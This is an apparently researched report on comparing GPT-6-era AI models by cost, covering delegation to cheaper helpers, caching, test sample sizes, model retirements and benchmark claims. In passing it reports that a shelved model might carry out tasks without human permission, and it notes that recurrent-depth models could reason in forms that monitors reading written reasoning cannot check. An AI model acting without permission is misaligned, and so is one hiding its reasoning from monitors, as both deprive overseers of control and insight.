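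The helper doesn't need to be capable of the whole job. Qwen solved only 5 of 30 DeepSWE tasks on its own and a model with 2 billion parameters solved none, yet the smaller model reduced Sol's cost by almost as much. Gu and Lin didn't test Luna as a helper. If it used as many tokens as Qwen, it would add at most 33 cents per task, and the total would still be less than half of $2.11.

Much of the saving came from a short set of instructions for Sol to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for brief reports and stop keeping a task list. These instructions cut the bill by 40% even when the subagents also ran on Sol. Without them, Sol solved only 22 tasks with the smallest helper. A company could therefore try better instructions before adding a second model. However, 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

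The helper cuts costs most on long jobs. On tasks that took Sol more than 200 calls, it reduced Sol's bill to about a quarter. On tasks with fewer than 25 calls, the bill fell only to about 60%, and in 11% of cases it rose. The savings also depend on the main model. Claude Opus 5.5 makes far fewer calls than Sol, and its bill fell only to 69%.

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) was less encouraging. It recalculated the cost of 600 recorded coding jobs and found that delegation raised the cost in half of the settings. But the cheaper model there only summarized individual tool results, typically under 300 tokens long, so there was little to save. Delegent hands over whole stretches of work, which cut the calls to Sol from 176 to 47 per task. Reducing those calls is a better target because rereading earlier text can make up as much as 73% of an agent's cost even with caching, according to *System Optimizations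 for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

Delegating more doesn't necessarily improve the work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 used subagents in 89% of its attempts at accounting tasks. The paper attributes this to the model's preferences, since the models that delegated most didn't gain the most from a different harness.

#### Spotify's shunt

An engineer at Spotify built shunt, a tool that delegates simple file reading to a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in Spotify's example. When Claude Code tries to read a whole file of more than 350 lines, shunt blocks the read and directs Claude Code to the cheaper model, which reads the file and answers a specific question about it in a few bullet points. The cheaper model can also write predictable code, such as tests that follow an existing pattern. An earlier version of shunt relied on written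 instructions, which Claude could ignore.

On a large Java codebase, shunt reduced the tokens that Claude used for bulk reading by about 90%. In one test that Tenten lists, a 4,014-line file took 5,737 tokens instead of 33,684. The total bill would fall by less than 90%, because that figure excludes the cheaper model's tokens and Claude's other work. At GPT-6 prices, having Luna read the 4,014-line file for Sol would cost about 2 cents, compared with about 7 cents for reading it directly with Sol. Using Luna would also make each later Sol call about half a cent cheaper, because Sol's context would be shorter.

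Spotify doesn't delegate debugging, architectural decisions or safety-critical code to the cheaper model. In testing, that model missed a subtle thread-safety bug, an error that appears when parts of a program run at the same time. Claude found it within seconds once it had the right context. Claude also does the editing, because the cheaper model's summaries don't give reliable line numbers.

### Changing models in the middle of a job

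Delegation leaves the main model's cache intact, but moving the whole conversation to another model loses it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching reduced the cost of long agent tasks by about 41% to 81%, so losing the cache can be expensive.

Kumar points out that a cheaper model's price for fresh input therefore has to be lower than the more expensive model's price for cached input. Dividing the first price by the second also gives a break-even point for having the cheaper model summarize a tool result. A very short summary saves money if the main model has more than that number of calls left. The table applies this rule to OpenAI's prices per million tokens.

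| Main model | Its cached input | Cheaper model | Its fresh input | Break-even, in later calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 1 |

Moving a single call from Astra to Sol can cost more than leaving it on Astra. By the 20th call of the 40-call agent, the conversation is 48,000 tokens long. That call would cost at least 10.1 cents on Sol, but 9.6 cents on Astra, where most of the text is already cached. If the job then stays on Sol, the savings cover the extra cost by the next call. Switching from Sol to Astra at the same point costs 60 cents for writing the conversation to Astra's cache alone. Giving Astra a short summary is cheaper, but the summary may leave out something it needs.

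Frequent switching can still be worthwhile. *Switchcraft* accounted for lost caches and found it best to choose a model afresh at every turn. Staying with the current model for as long as the router expected it to succeed was 7.3% more expensive, with similar accuracy. The conversations in that test were probably much shorter than a long coding job.

Rereading the text also takes time, though usually not much. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that rereading added 31% to 54% to the time spent processing prompts, but less than two seconds per task.

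Delegating to another model adds waiting time. With Qwen running on Gu and Lin's own hardware, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25. If a developer who costs $60 an hour has to wait the extra 13 minutes, the delay costs $13, ten times what the helper saves. This kind of delegation makes more sense for jobs that run in the background. Spotify's delegated calls typically take 10 to 30 seconds, which is why shunt leaves short files to Claude. With escalation, the hardest jobs are the slowest because they go through the cheaper model's attempt, the check and then the more expensive model's attempt.

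### Errors that carry over from step to step

Suppose Luna extracts the price, quantity and discount from an order, and Sol calculates the payment. If Luna misreads the discount, the payment will be wrong even if Sol's arithmetic is correct, and replacing Sol with Astra wouldn't fix it.

Checks are most useful when one model hands its work to the next. On search tasks, Delegent's helpers have to quote their evidence, and the program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited document. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the helper misunderstood. On coding tasks, the instructions tell Sol that reports can be wrong and that it should check a fact before basing a fix on it.

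Before Sol starts, a program can calculate the order's total from the price, quantity and discount and compare it with the printed total. Sol could also read the original document, which would cost about 0.6 cents for 3,000 tokens. But if Sol has to read every order, there is little reason to have Luna read them first.

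## Testing the choice and revising it when models change

A benchmark can't show how often Luna will misread a particular company's invoices. OpenAI advises customers changing models to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare outputs, delay and cost before moving live work. The same test works for choosing between tiers.

### Running the test

The company first needs real jobs with known answers. Paid invoices are a good source, because the accounting system holds amounts that someone has checked. For coding, a developer can take bugs the team has fixed, give the model the code from before each fix, and run the tests that came with the fix. The model mustn't have access to the later code, or it may copy the solution. A random sample of recent work is better than a collection of memorable failures, which would make every model look bad.

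Each candidate then runs all the jobs at two or more effort settings. For extraction, the candidates could be GPT-6 Luna with no reasoning and at medium effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol at low and medium effort. OpenAI scheduled its own testing tool, Evals, to shut down on 30 November and sends customers to Promptfoo.

For every run, the company records whether the job succeeded, what it cost, how long it took and what kind of error occurred. The kind of error can change which model is the better choice. Suppose Luna gets 6 of every 100 fields wrong, but 5 of those are blanks that a program catches and sends to Sol. Sol gets only 4 wrong, but all 4 are plausible values that nobody notices. Luna is then the safer model despite its lower accuracy, because it makes 1 undetected error per 100 fields and Sol makes 4.

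The best choice is the model and setting with the lowest total cost, including reruns, corrections, waiting time and damage from undetected failures. The winner's test score probably overstates its performance a little. If eight combinations of model and effort were all 95% accurate and their errors were independent, the highest scorer in a test of 200 fields would still get about 97% by luck. The company should hold back some cases and test the winner on them before relying on its score.

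Once the model is doing live work, someone has to keep grading a random sample of its results, including those that passed the automatic checks. Grading 200 fields a week takes about half an hour at ten seconds each. At an error rate of 6%, the sample would contain about 12 errors, give or take three or four. A week with 15 errors is within normal variation, but 20 suggests that the documents or the model's behavior have changed.

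Measuring rare failures requires much larger samples. If an agent completes 300 jobs without making an unauthorized payment, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. For an agent that handles 10,000 payments a month, that could still mean up to about 100 unauthorized payments, so limiting its permissions is more useful than running a longer test.

### How many cases a comparison needs

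The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the difference between the models. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the models have success rates p₁ and p₂ and each runs its own separate cases, the number needed per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

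Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

Running the same cases on both models usually reduces this number. Some documents are hard for every model, and with separate samples one model may get more of them by chance. With the same cases, this can't happen, and only the cases where exactly one model is right help to tell the models apart. The formula becomes

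n ≈ 7.85 × share of cases where exactly one model is right ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The table shows the results of both formulas for Microsoft's extraction scores and the DeepSWE coding scores. The last column is based on the assumption that the weaker model fails three quarters of the cases that the stronger one fails.

| Comparison | Success rates | Separate cases, per model | Same cases on both |
|---|---|---|---|
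| Luna without examples, GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.82%, 95.74% | 590 | 310 |
| Luna with examples, GPT-6.1 Sol without | 94.16%, 95.74% | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra on coding | 68.8%, 74.1% | 1,140 | 510 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra on extraction | 95.74%, 95.95% | 140,000 | 40,000 |

Using the same cases for both models also saves labeling. Two separate samples of 3,000 fields need 6,000 correct answers, while a shared set of 1,200 fields needs only 1,200. If the models' errors were completely unrelated, the shared set would need about 3,000 fields, which is still half the labeling.

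The sample sizes for extraction are correct only if errors in different fields are independent, but errors probably cluster in difficult documents. With ten fields per document and a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same document, a test that would otherwise need 3,000 fields needs 5,700. A company should count documents as well as fields and include as many different documents as it can.

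Few companies have 510 coding jobs with known answers. Running that many, at 40 calls each, on both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,550 with caching, and a company would have to use Sol instead of Astra on about 850 live jobs to recover that cost. A 50-job test would cost about $150, but it could reliably detect only a gap of around 17 points. That is enough to notice that a model can't do the work, but not to choose between two good ones.

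Two models that show no difference in a test may still differ, but the test limits how large the difference is likely to be. Suppose Sol and Astra score the same on 3,000 shared fields. Under the table's assumptions, Astra is unlikely to be more than about half a percentage point better. On the batch of 100,000 documents, that would mean 500 fewer errors for an extra $3,600, or $7.20 per avoided error. A company whose errors cost $1 each can therefore choose Sol without knowing which model is more accurate.

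A 140,000-field test would waste money here. With one field per document, the model runs alone would cost about $1,260 on Sol and $6,300 on Astra, a total of more than twice the $3,600 at stake in the batch.

### What replaced the September models

The September lineup lasted a week. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra at its DevDay event on 29 September, but announced the day before that it was shelving the model. In the Gizmodo article *With No Astra to Release, OpenAI Pivots to New GPT-6.1 Sol Model*, Dellinger (2026) reported that the team worried the model had "regressed" in safety and might carry out tasks without human permission. At the event, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the existing Astra.

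Early reports by Dellinger and Wheatley gave the new Sol's price as 10 cents per million tokens, but that is the price of cached input. A budget based on those reports could be too low by a factor of 20 for fresh input and 100 for output.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software release and end-of-support dates. OpenAI hasn't replaced GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, so tests of it remain valid.

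The table shows the lineup in late November, with prices in US dollars per million tokens. Terra's prices come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026), and the advice for Sol and Astra comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Focused, high-volume tasks |
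| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | Visual reasoning, precise computer use, clear writing |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | Complex work at lower cost |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | The most demanding tasks |

Astra now costs four times as much per token as Sol, down from five. The new Sol also seems able to do more of the coding work that went to Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, it came within half a point of the new Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The new Astra improved more in science, scoring nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science.

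Terra fills the large gap between Luna and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* suggests it for reading invoices and entering their details into accounting software, a job that combines Luna's extraction with computer use. OpenAI reports that Terra at medium effort performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at a tenth of the price per token.

Terra is also worth testing on plain extraction. The batch of 100,000 documents would cost $450 on Terra without reasoning, compared with $45 on Luna and $900 on Sol. If Terra got at least 93.7% of fields right, each error avoided would cost 22 cents or less, no more than with Sol.

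OpenAI doesn't always update its documentation when it releases a new model. In late November, its guide to GPT-6 still labeled GPT-6 Astra "Highest intelligence", although GPT-6.2 Astra had scored higher on OpenAI's own tests. Anyone following that guide would pay 25% more for fresh input and output than they would with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Shutdowns and outdated recommendations

On 23 October OpenAI shut down a group of older models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said the 2026 shutdowns were meant to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Companies that still used these models had to switch, and the replacements OpenAI suggested were often not the cheapest.

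OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as replacements for the models in the October shutdowns. Digital Matters' *OpenAI's Recommended Migration Path Costs Twice What You Need to Spend* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol then cost twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored five points lower on Artificial Analysis' index. It blamed the recommendations on entries that nobody had updated. The price difference has probably grown since, because GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price was due to end on 30 November.

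OpenAI did update its advice for GPT-5 nano, which shuts down on 11 December. A forum thread, *Clarification needed*, lists GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement. By early October OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Luna, and by November it recommended GPT-6 Luna. A company that moved to GPT-5.4 nano will soon have to move again, since that model shuts down on 1 April 2027.

A replacement can also be in a different tier from the model it replaces. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, and it recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. A company that used the small models for sorting emails and the large ones for harder work should test Luna on each job separately, even though Luna may well be better than all four models.

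OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. Specialized variants get at least three months, while preview models may get only two weeks. Software can look up a model's shutdown date through the API.

### Did GPT-6.2 become cheaper by reasoning less?

OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) found the same drop in tokens but called the models "underthinking outliers".

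The data came from Agent Duel, a system the blogger micjm is building in which AI models compete on the same real tasks and users vote on the results. For each model, micjm compared the median number of tokens with the number its opponents used on the same tasks. The output-token comparison covered 18 models with more than 100 votes each. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used fairly normal amounts of reasoning, while both GPT-6.2 models used unusually little.

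Most of these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value, the probability of a drop at least this large if nothing had changed, was 0.00013 for Sol's reasoning tokens and 0.0064 for Astra's. For output tokens, it was 0.0055 for Sol and 0.022 for Astra. With four tests, a stricter threshold of 0.0125 is appropriate, and Astra's drop in output tokens does not meet it.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a drop, and the post shows the sizes only in charts. If the GPT-6.2 models faced newer opponents that reason at greater length, their token use relative to those opponents would fall even if their own reasoning hadn't changed. Agent Duel's users also chose which tasks to submit, and those tasks may not resemble another company's work.

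Other figures also suggest that token use fell. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The new prices alone cut Astra's bill for the 40-call agent job by only 39%. If the exam has a similar token mix, the new model must also have used at least about 45% fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' results imply that GPT-6.2 Sol cost about 49 cents per task, compared with 72 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same token prices. Unless the index changed between the two tests, GPT-6.2 Sol probably used fewer tokens.

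Fewer tokens may mean that a model is more efficient or that it gives up too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, unfinished assignments and confusing summaries, but also praised Astra for finding problems that other models missed. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. If so, those reviews partly describe a version that customers never got.

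Still, some of the complaints match OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and that it can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer. The guide offers instructions to correct both, and adds that higher effort can help the model persist through its final checks. A fair test of GPT-6.2 should therefore include one effort level above the setting the old model used, and count stopping early as a separate type of error. If GPT-6.2 Sol at high effort costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol at medium, the test should compare those two settings.

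### Tying each rule to a tested version

A good routing rule includes the exact model, the effort setting, the version of the instructions, and the date and result of the company's test, such as "invoices: GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning, instructions version 3, 94% of fields correct on 12 November". "Send code review to Sol" is too vague, because Sol has meant four different models since July.

The software also has to name a specific model, because some names are aliases that OpenAI can point at a different model. OpenAI changed the model behind one alias, chat-latest, four times between early May and early August, and it recommends fixed models for live products. Other aliases stay with one dated version and expire with it, so switching from GPT-5 mini's dated name to its short name doesn't avoid the December shutdown.

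The effort setting belongs in the rule because the available settings differ between versions. GPT-6 Sol can run without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol can't, and OpenAI tells customers moving to GPT-6.2 to use low effort instead. A company that ran extraction on GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off will probably pay more on the newer models, even though their token prices are the same or lower.

Changing only the model's name can also break caching. GPT-6.2 places text from the API's instructions field after the conversation instead of before it, so the instructions are no longer part of the repeated beginning that can be cached. If the 40-call agent had 10,000 tokens of such instructions, processing them uncached on every call would add about 74 cents to a 61-cent job on GPT-6.2 Sol. Moving the instructions to the start of the input fixes this.

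Routing within a job also needs retesting. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API drops the model's earlier reasoning after some switches between models, including downgrades. An agent that plans with Astra and continues the same conversation with Sol may have to repeat work, so a handover that saved money with the September models may no longer save any.

A company should retest when OpenAI releases a new version in a tier it uses, changes a price or announces a shutdown. It should also retest when it changes its own instructions, tools or type of document, or when the weekly sample shows more errors than usual. With five releases in the eleven weeks from 3 September, a full comparison every time would be excessive, but a small one is usually affordable. Running fifty 40-call jobs on both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $70. GPT-6.1 Sol saves 18 cents per job, so the savings cover the cost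 of the test after about 390 jobs.

Fifty jobs can reveal only a serious decline, so the company should move a small share of live work first and keep the old model available until the weekly samples look normal. Anyone still using GPT-6 Sol has time to do this, because OpenAI hasn't announced a shutdown date for it.

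## Is cost-effectiveness becoming the most important benchmark?

*OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Sol and Luna Models, Sells Them as Mini-Astras* (Wright, 2026), published by the technology site Gizmodo, covers the 22 September launch and describes the two models as lighter and more affordable versions of Astra. Its subheading claims more broadly that "cost-effectiveness is becoming the most important AI benchmark."

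The article gives two reasons for thinking that cost-effectiveness is becoming the most important benchmark. Growing numbers of individual and business customers were complaining about high and sometimes unpredictable token bills. And on the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said would cost 40% less than its predecessor for typical workloads. This is decent evidence that price had become a selling point, but it doesn't compare price with anything else customers care about, so "most important" needs more support.

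### Are Sol and Luna small versions of Astra?

OpenAI said only that it trained Sol and Luna with "similar methods as GPT-6 Astra". Models can share training methods and still have very different abilities. A buyer might take "mini-Astra" to mean more than similar training, such as a small model trained to imitate Astra's answers, or one with the same strengths at a slightly lower level.

Gizmodo asked OpenAI whether the similar methods included recurrent depth, but OpenAI had not replied by publication. A model with recurrent depth runs its calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so more of its reasoning can happen in numbers that people can't read. The answer matters more for safety than for dividing work, because OpenAI relies partly on written reasoning to monitor its agents.

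Test results are more useful to a buyer. The table shows September scores at max effort on two Artificial Analysis measures, the general Intelligence Index and the Coding Agent Index. Cost is the average per task in the Intelligence Index. The scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the other two models' scores follow from point differences the company published on 29 September.

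| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 | 55 |

GPT-6 Sol was closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra. It scored only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index, while Astra scored six points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out a week later, gained five points, so "mini-Astra" describes it much better than it describes GPT-6 Sol.

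GPT-6 Sol does resemble Astra in how it handles questions it can't answer. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60% for GPT-6 Sol and 51% for Astra. GPT-6 Sol's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was more than three quarters as large as Astra's, and this similarity may be because of their similar training.

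GPT-6 Sol seems to have achieved a smaller share of Astra's improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score but did not exceed it, GPT-6 Sol scored about 47%, and its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was a little over a third of Astra's.

The description fits Luna less well. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives the previous Luna a score of 37 at max effort, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and a cost of about one cent per task at low effort. On OpenAI's security test, GPT-6 Luna scored less than half as much as Astra.

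A mini-Astra may also be less safe than Astra. OpenAI said it trained Sol and Luna with the same alignment safeguards, but Sol did worse than Astra on the message-board test.

### A better model or a lower price?

Commentators disagreed about what OpenAI had achieved. Franzen wrote that both models beat their predecessors on benchmarks at half the price or less. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) called the launch a price cut "dressed as a model launch", saying that capability was flat and that Luna was worse than its predecessor.

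For Sol, the independent figures support Digital Matters on capability and Franzen on value. The general score rose by one point, and the cost per task fell by 47%. Sol's token prices fell by exactly half, so the same token use would have cost about $1.00 per task. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05, so it probably used slightly more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. The whole saving came from lower token prices, but customers still get the same quality for about half the money.

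It is less clear whether GPT-6 Sol was better value than every other model. Testers often plot scores against cost and draw a line, called the cost frontier or Pareto frontier, through the models that no other model beats on both. In early September, Astra at low effort was on this line, at $0.82 per task. GPT-6 Sol at max effort cost more, so Astra was the better buy if it scored 48 or higher at low effort. The case for GPT-6.1 Sol is clearer, because Artificial Analysis found that no cheaper model matched its score at any effort level.

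The evidence that Luna got worse is weaker. Digital Matters lists Luna's two-point drop alongside Sol's one-point gain, but Luna's figure comes from the Coding Agent Index and Sol's from the general one. A company can't infer much about how well Luna reads invoices from a small drop in coding. The drop is also smaller than the three points GPT-6.1 Sol gained on the coding index when run at xhigh effort instead of max. Meanwhile, Luna's token prices fell by at least half.

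### Evidence that cost is becoming more important

Artificial Analysis gave cost more prominence during 2026. In June, it began including cached tokens in its cost figures, which makes them more realistic for agents, and listed cost per task among its key results (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, showed cost per task as one of three headline measures, alongside intelligence and speed.

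OpenAI also emphasized cost-effectiveness in its marketing. In July, its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* promoted GPT-5.6 Luna as comparable to the best models of a year earlier, at about 6% of the cost per task. OpenAI cut prices several times that summer, and at the September launch it published cost comparisons with rival models alongside Sol's scores.

Competition among low-cost models was close. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at $0.31. All three cost less than Z AI's GLM-5.2, which had come in at $0.32 a week earlier. By November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models made up most of the cost frontier, with Anthropic and Meta the only other companies on it.

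GPT-5.6 Terra shows how a cost measure can change a buying decision. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave Terra 55 points, between Luna's 51 and Sol's 59, at about half of Sol's cost per task, so it looked like a sensible compromise. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) then compared the models at every effort level and found that, for each Terra setting, some setting of Luna or Sol gave a higher score at no extra cost, or the same score for less. OpenAI later cut Terra's price and left it out of the September lineup, possibly for this reason.

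### Evidence that capability still comes first

Artificial Analysis still ranks models by capability, and its Intelligence Index doesn't include cost. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October, it announced the leaders by score: Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Its November report on GPT-6.2 began with Astra's second place and covered cost afterwards.

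A cost figure also means little without a capability score. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort costs about one-eightieth as much as Astra at low effort, but a ranking by cost alone would put Luna ahead even if it completed none of the tasks.

Cheap models can look nearly as good as expensive ones because the tests are too easy. The day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond from its set of tests because the best models' scores had almost no room to rise. It added work on long documents and on projects that would take people several weeks. The October version replaced more tests, and the leading model's advantage over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often the cheap alternative, so a buyer looking at the older tests could have concluded that paying for the best model gained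 almost nothing.

OpenAI's own prices are also mixed evidence. Three weeks before it halved Sol's price, it launched Astra at a much higher price per token than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about 60% more per task in the general index and scored six points higher. OpenAI evidently expected some customers to pay the higher price.

In research mathematics, there may be no cheaper model that can do the work. Astra helped improve the bound on gaps between primes, and a model that could only reproduce the old bound would have been no use for this, however little it cost.

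### What companies buy

Sales figures would be the best test of the subheading's claim, but the Gizmodo article gives none. Complaints about bills are weaker evidence, since people often complain about a price and pay it anyway. The history of ChatGPT's router is better evidence of what people choose, because OpenAI's free users preferred fast answers to better ones. But those users weren't paying for either, so their choice shows impatience more than a desire to save money.

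Sales figures would also need careful reading. Suppose a company sends 95% of its tokens to GPT-6 Luna and 5% to GPT-6 Astra, with the same mix of input and output on both. Astra would still account for 84% of its spending, so a survey of token use and a survey of spending could reach opposite conclusions about which model the company mainly uses.

Cheap models can also create new work instead of replacing expensive ones. In OpenAI's July post, Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, says GPT-5.6 Luna made uses possible that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. Luna's sales could grow because of uses like these even if nobody stops paying for Sol or Astra.

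### What a cost-per-task score leaves out

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the company calculates cost per task by adding up each test's charges for input, cached text, cache writes, reasoning and answers, then dividing the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the results across tests, using the same weights as in the index. This measures token charges well, but they are often a small part of what a job costs.

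#### Errors

Failed attempts count toward cost just as successful ones do. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that a top model can be the best value even for a routine request, if it gets the answer right the first time and so avoids retries, delay and review. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is correct when failures are expensive enough.

Artificial Analysis' September figures allow a rough estimate of how expensive a failure must be to justify using Astra. Astra cost $2.21 more per task than GPT-6 Sol and scored five points higher. If each point meant a success rate one percentage point higher, Astra would pay off once a failure cost more than $44. Compared with GPT-6.1 Sol, Astra cost $2.54 more per task and scored one point higher, which raises the threshold to $254.

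A single release thus raised the threshold for justifying Astra nearly sixfold within a week. The $254 figure is very approximate, though. The scores are rounded, so the real gap could be almost two points and the threshold as low as about $130. Index points also aren't quite success rates, because some of the tests score models by comparing their work with other models' work.

#### Checking time

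If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each result, the review adds $10 to every task. The total is then $13.26 on Astra and $10.72 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra is 24% more expensive with review included, compared with four and a half times as expensive without it. The totals would be equal if Astra's results took about two and a half minutes less to check.

On Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models on presentation. A reviewer may need more time with a good analysis that is badly laid out. Neither cost per task nor a score that counted only correct answers would measure that extra time.

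#### The effort setting

Astra's cost per task ranges from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max. GPT-5.6 Sol's range is proportionally wider, from $0.26 at low effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, to $1.99 at max. The headline comparisons mostly use max, so customers who keep the default setting will pay much less than the published figure and get a lower score.

The highest effort setting isn't always the best one. On the coding index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below Astra at max effort but one point above it at xhigh, where Sol cost less than 15% as much per task (less than about $1.06, compared with $7.09 for Astra). Someone who compared the models only at max would conclude that Astra was slightly better at coding, and might pay nearly seven times as much for a slightly lower score.

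#### Changing prices and tests

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index during Astra's first week, and the new ones took more work. Astra's cost per task rose from $1.67 to $3.26 and its score fell from 61 to 53, although OpenAI hadn't changed the model's token prices. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost also rose, from $1.04 in July to $1.99 in September, even though OpenAI had lowered its prices in between. Comparing costs from different versions of the index would therefore make AI seem to be getting more expensive while token prices were falling.

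The $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol is based on the promotional price. At the original price, the same tokens would cost between $2.49 and $2.99, depending on how much of the bill is for output tokens.

The choice of tests also determines whose costs the average represents. The October index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general tests. A company that mostly reads invoices and a physics laboratory both have very different mixes of work, so the cheapest model per task in the index might not be the cheapest for them.

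### A guide for buyers and a record of what AI can do

Cost per task is most useful to someone who already knows that several models can do the job. In Microsoft's extraction test, Sol and Astra were about equally accurate, so a company with 100,000 documents has little besides price to compare. Much of the work businesses buy is probably like this, and for these buyers the Gizmodo subheading is close to the truth.

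The claim that cost-effectiveness is becoming the most important benchmark goes too far for AI in general. Some tests measure whether a model can do something at all, and even one expensive success is enough to show that it can. For example, a mathematician needs a proof only once. A company that makes web browsers needs to know whether any model can find a serious flaw in its code, because an attacker may be willing to pay for the best model.

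High scores from expensive models also show buyers what they may soon get for less. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at a fraction of the cost. A company that could wait might have saved most of the bill, but one that needed the result in September had to pay for Astra.
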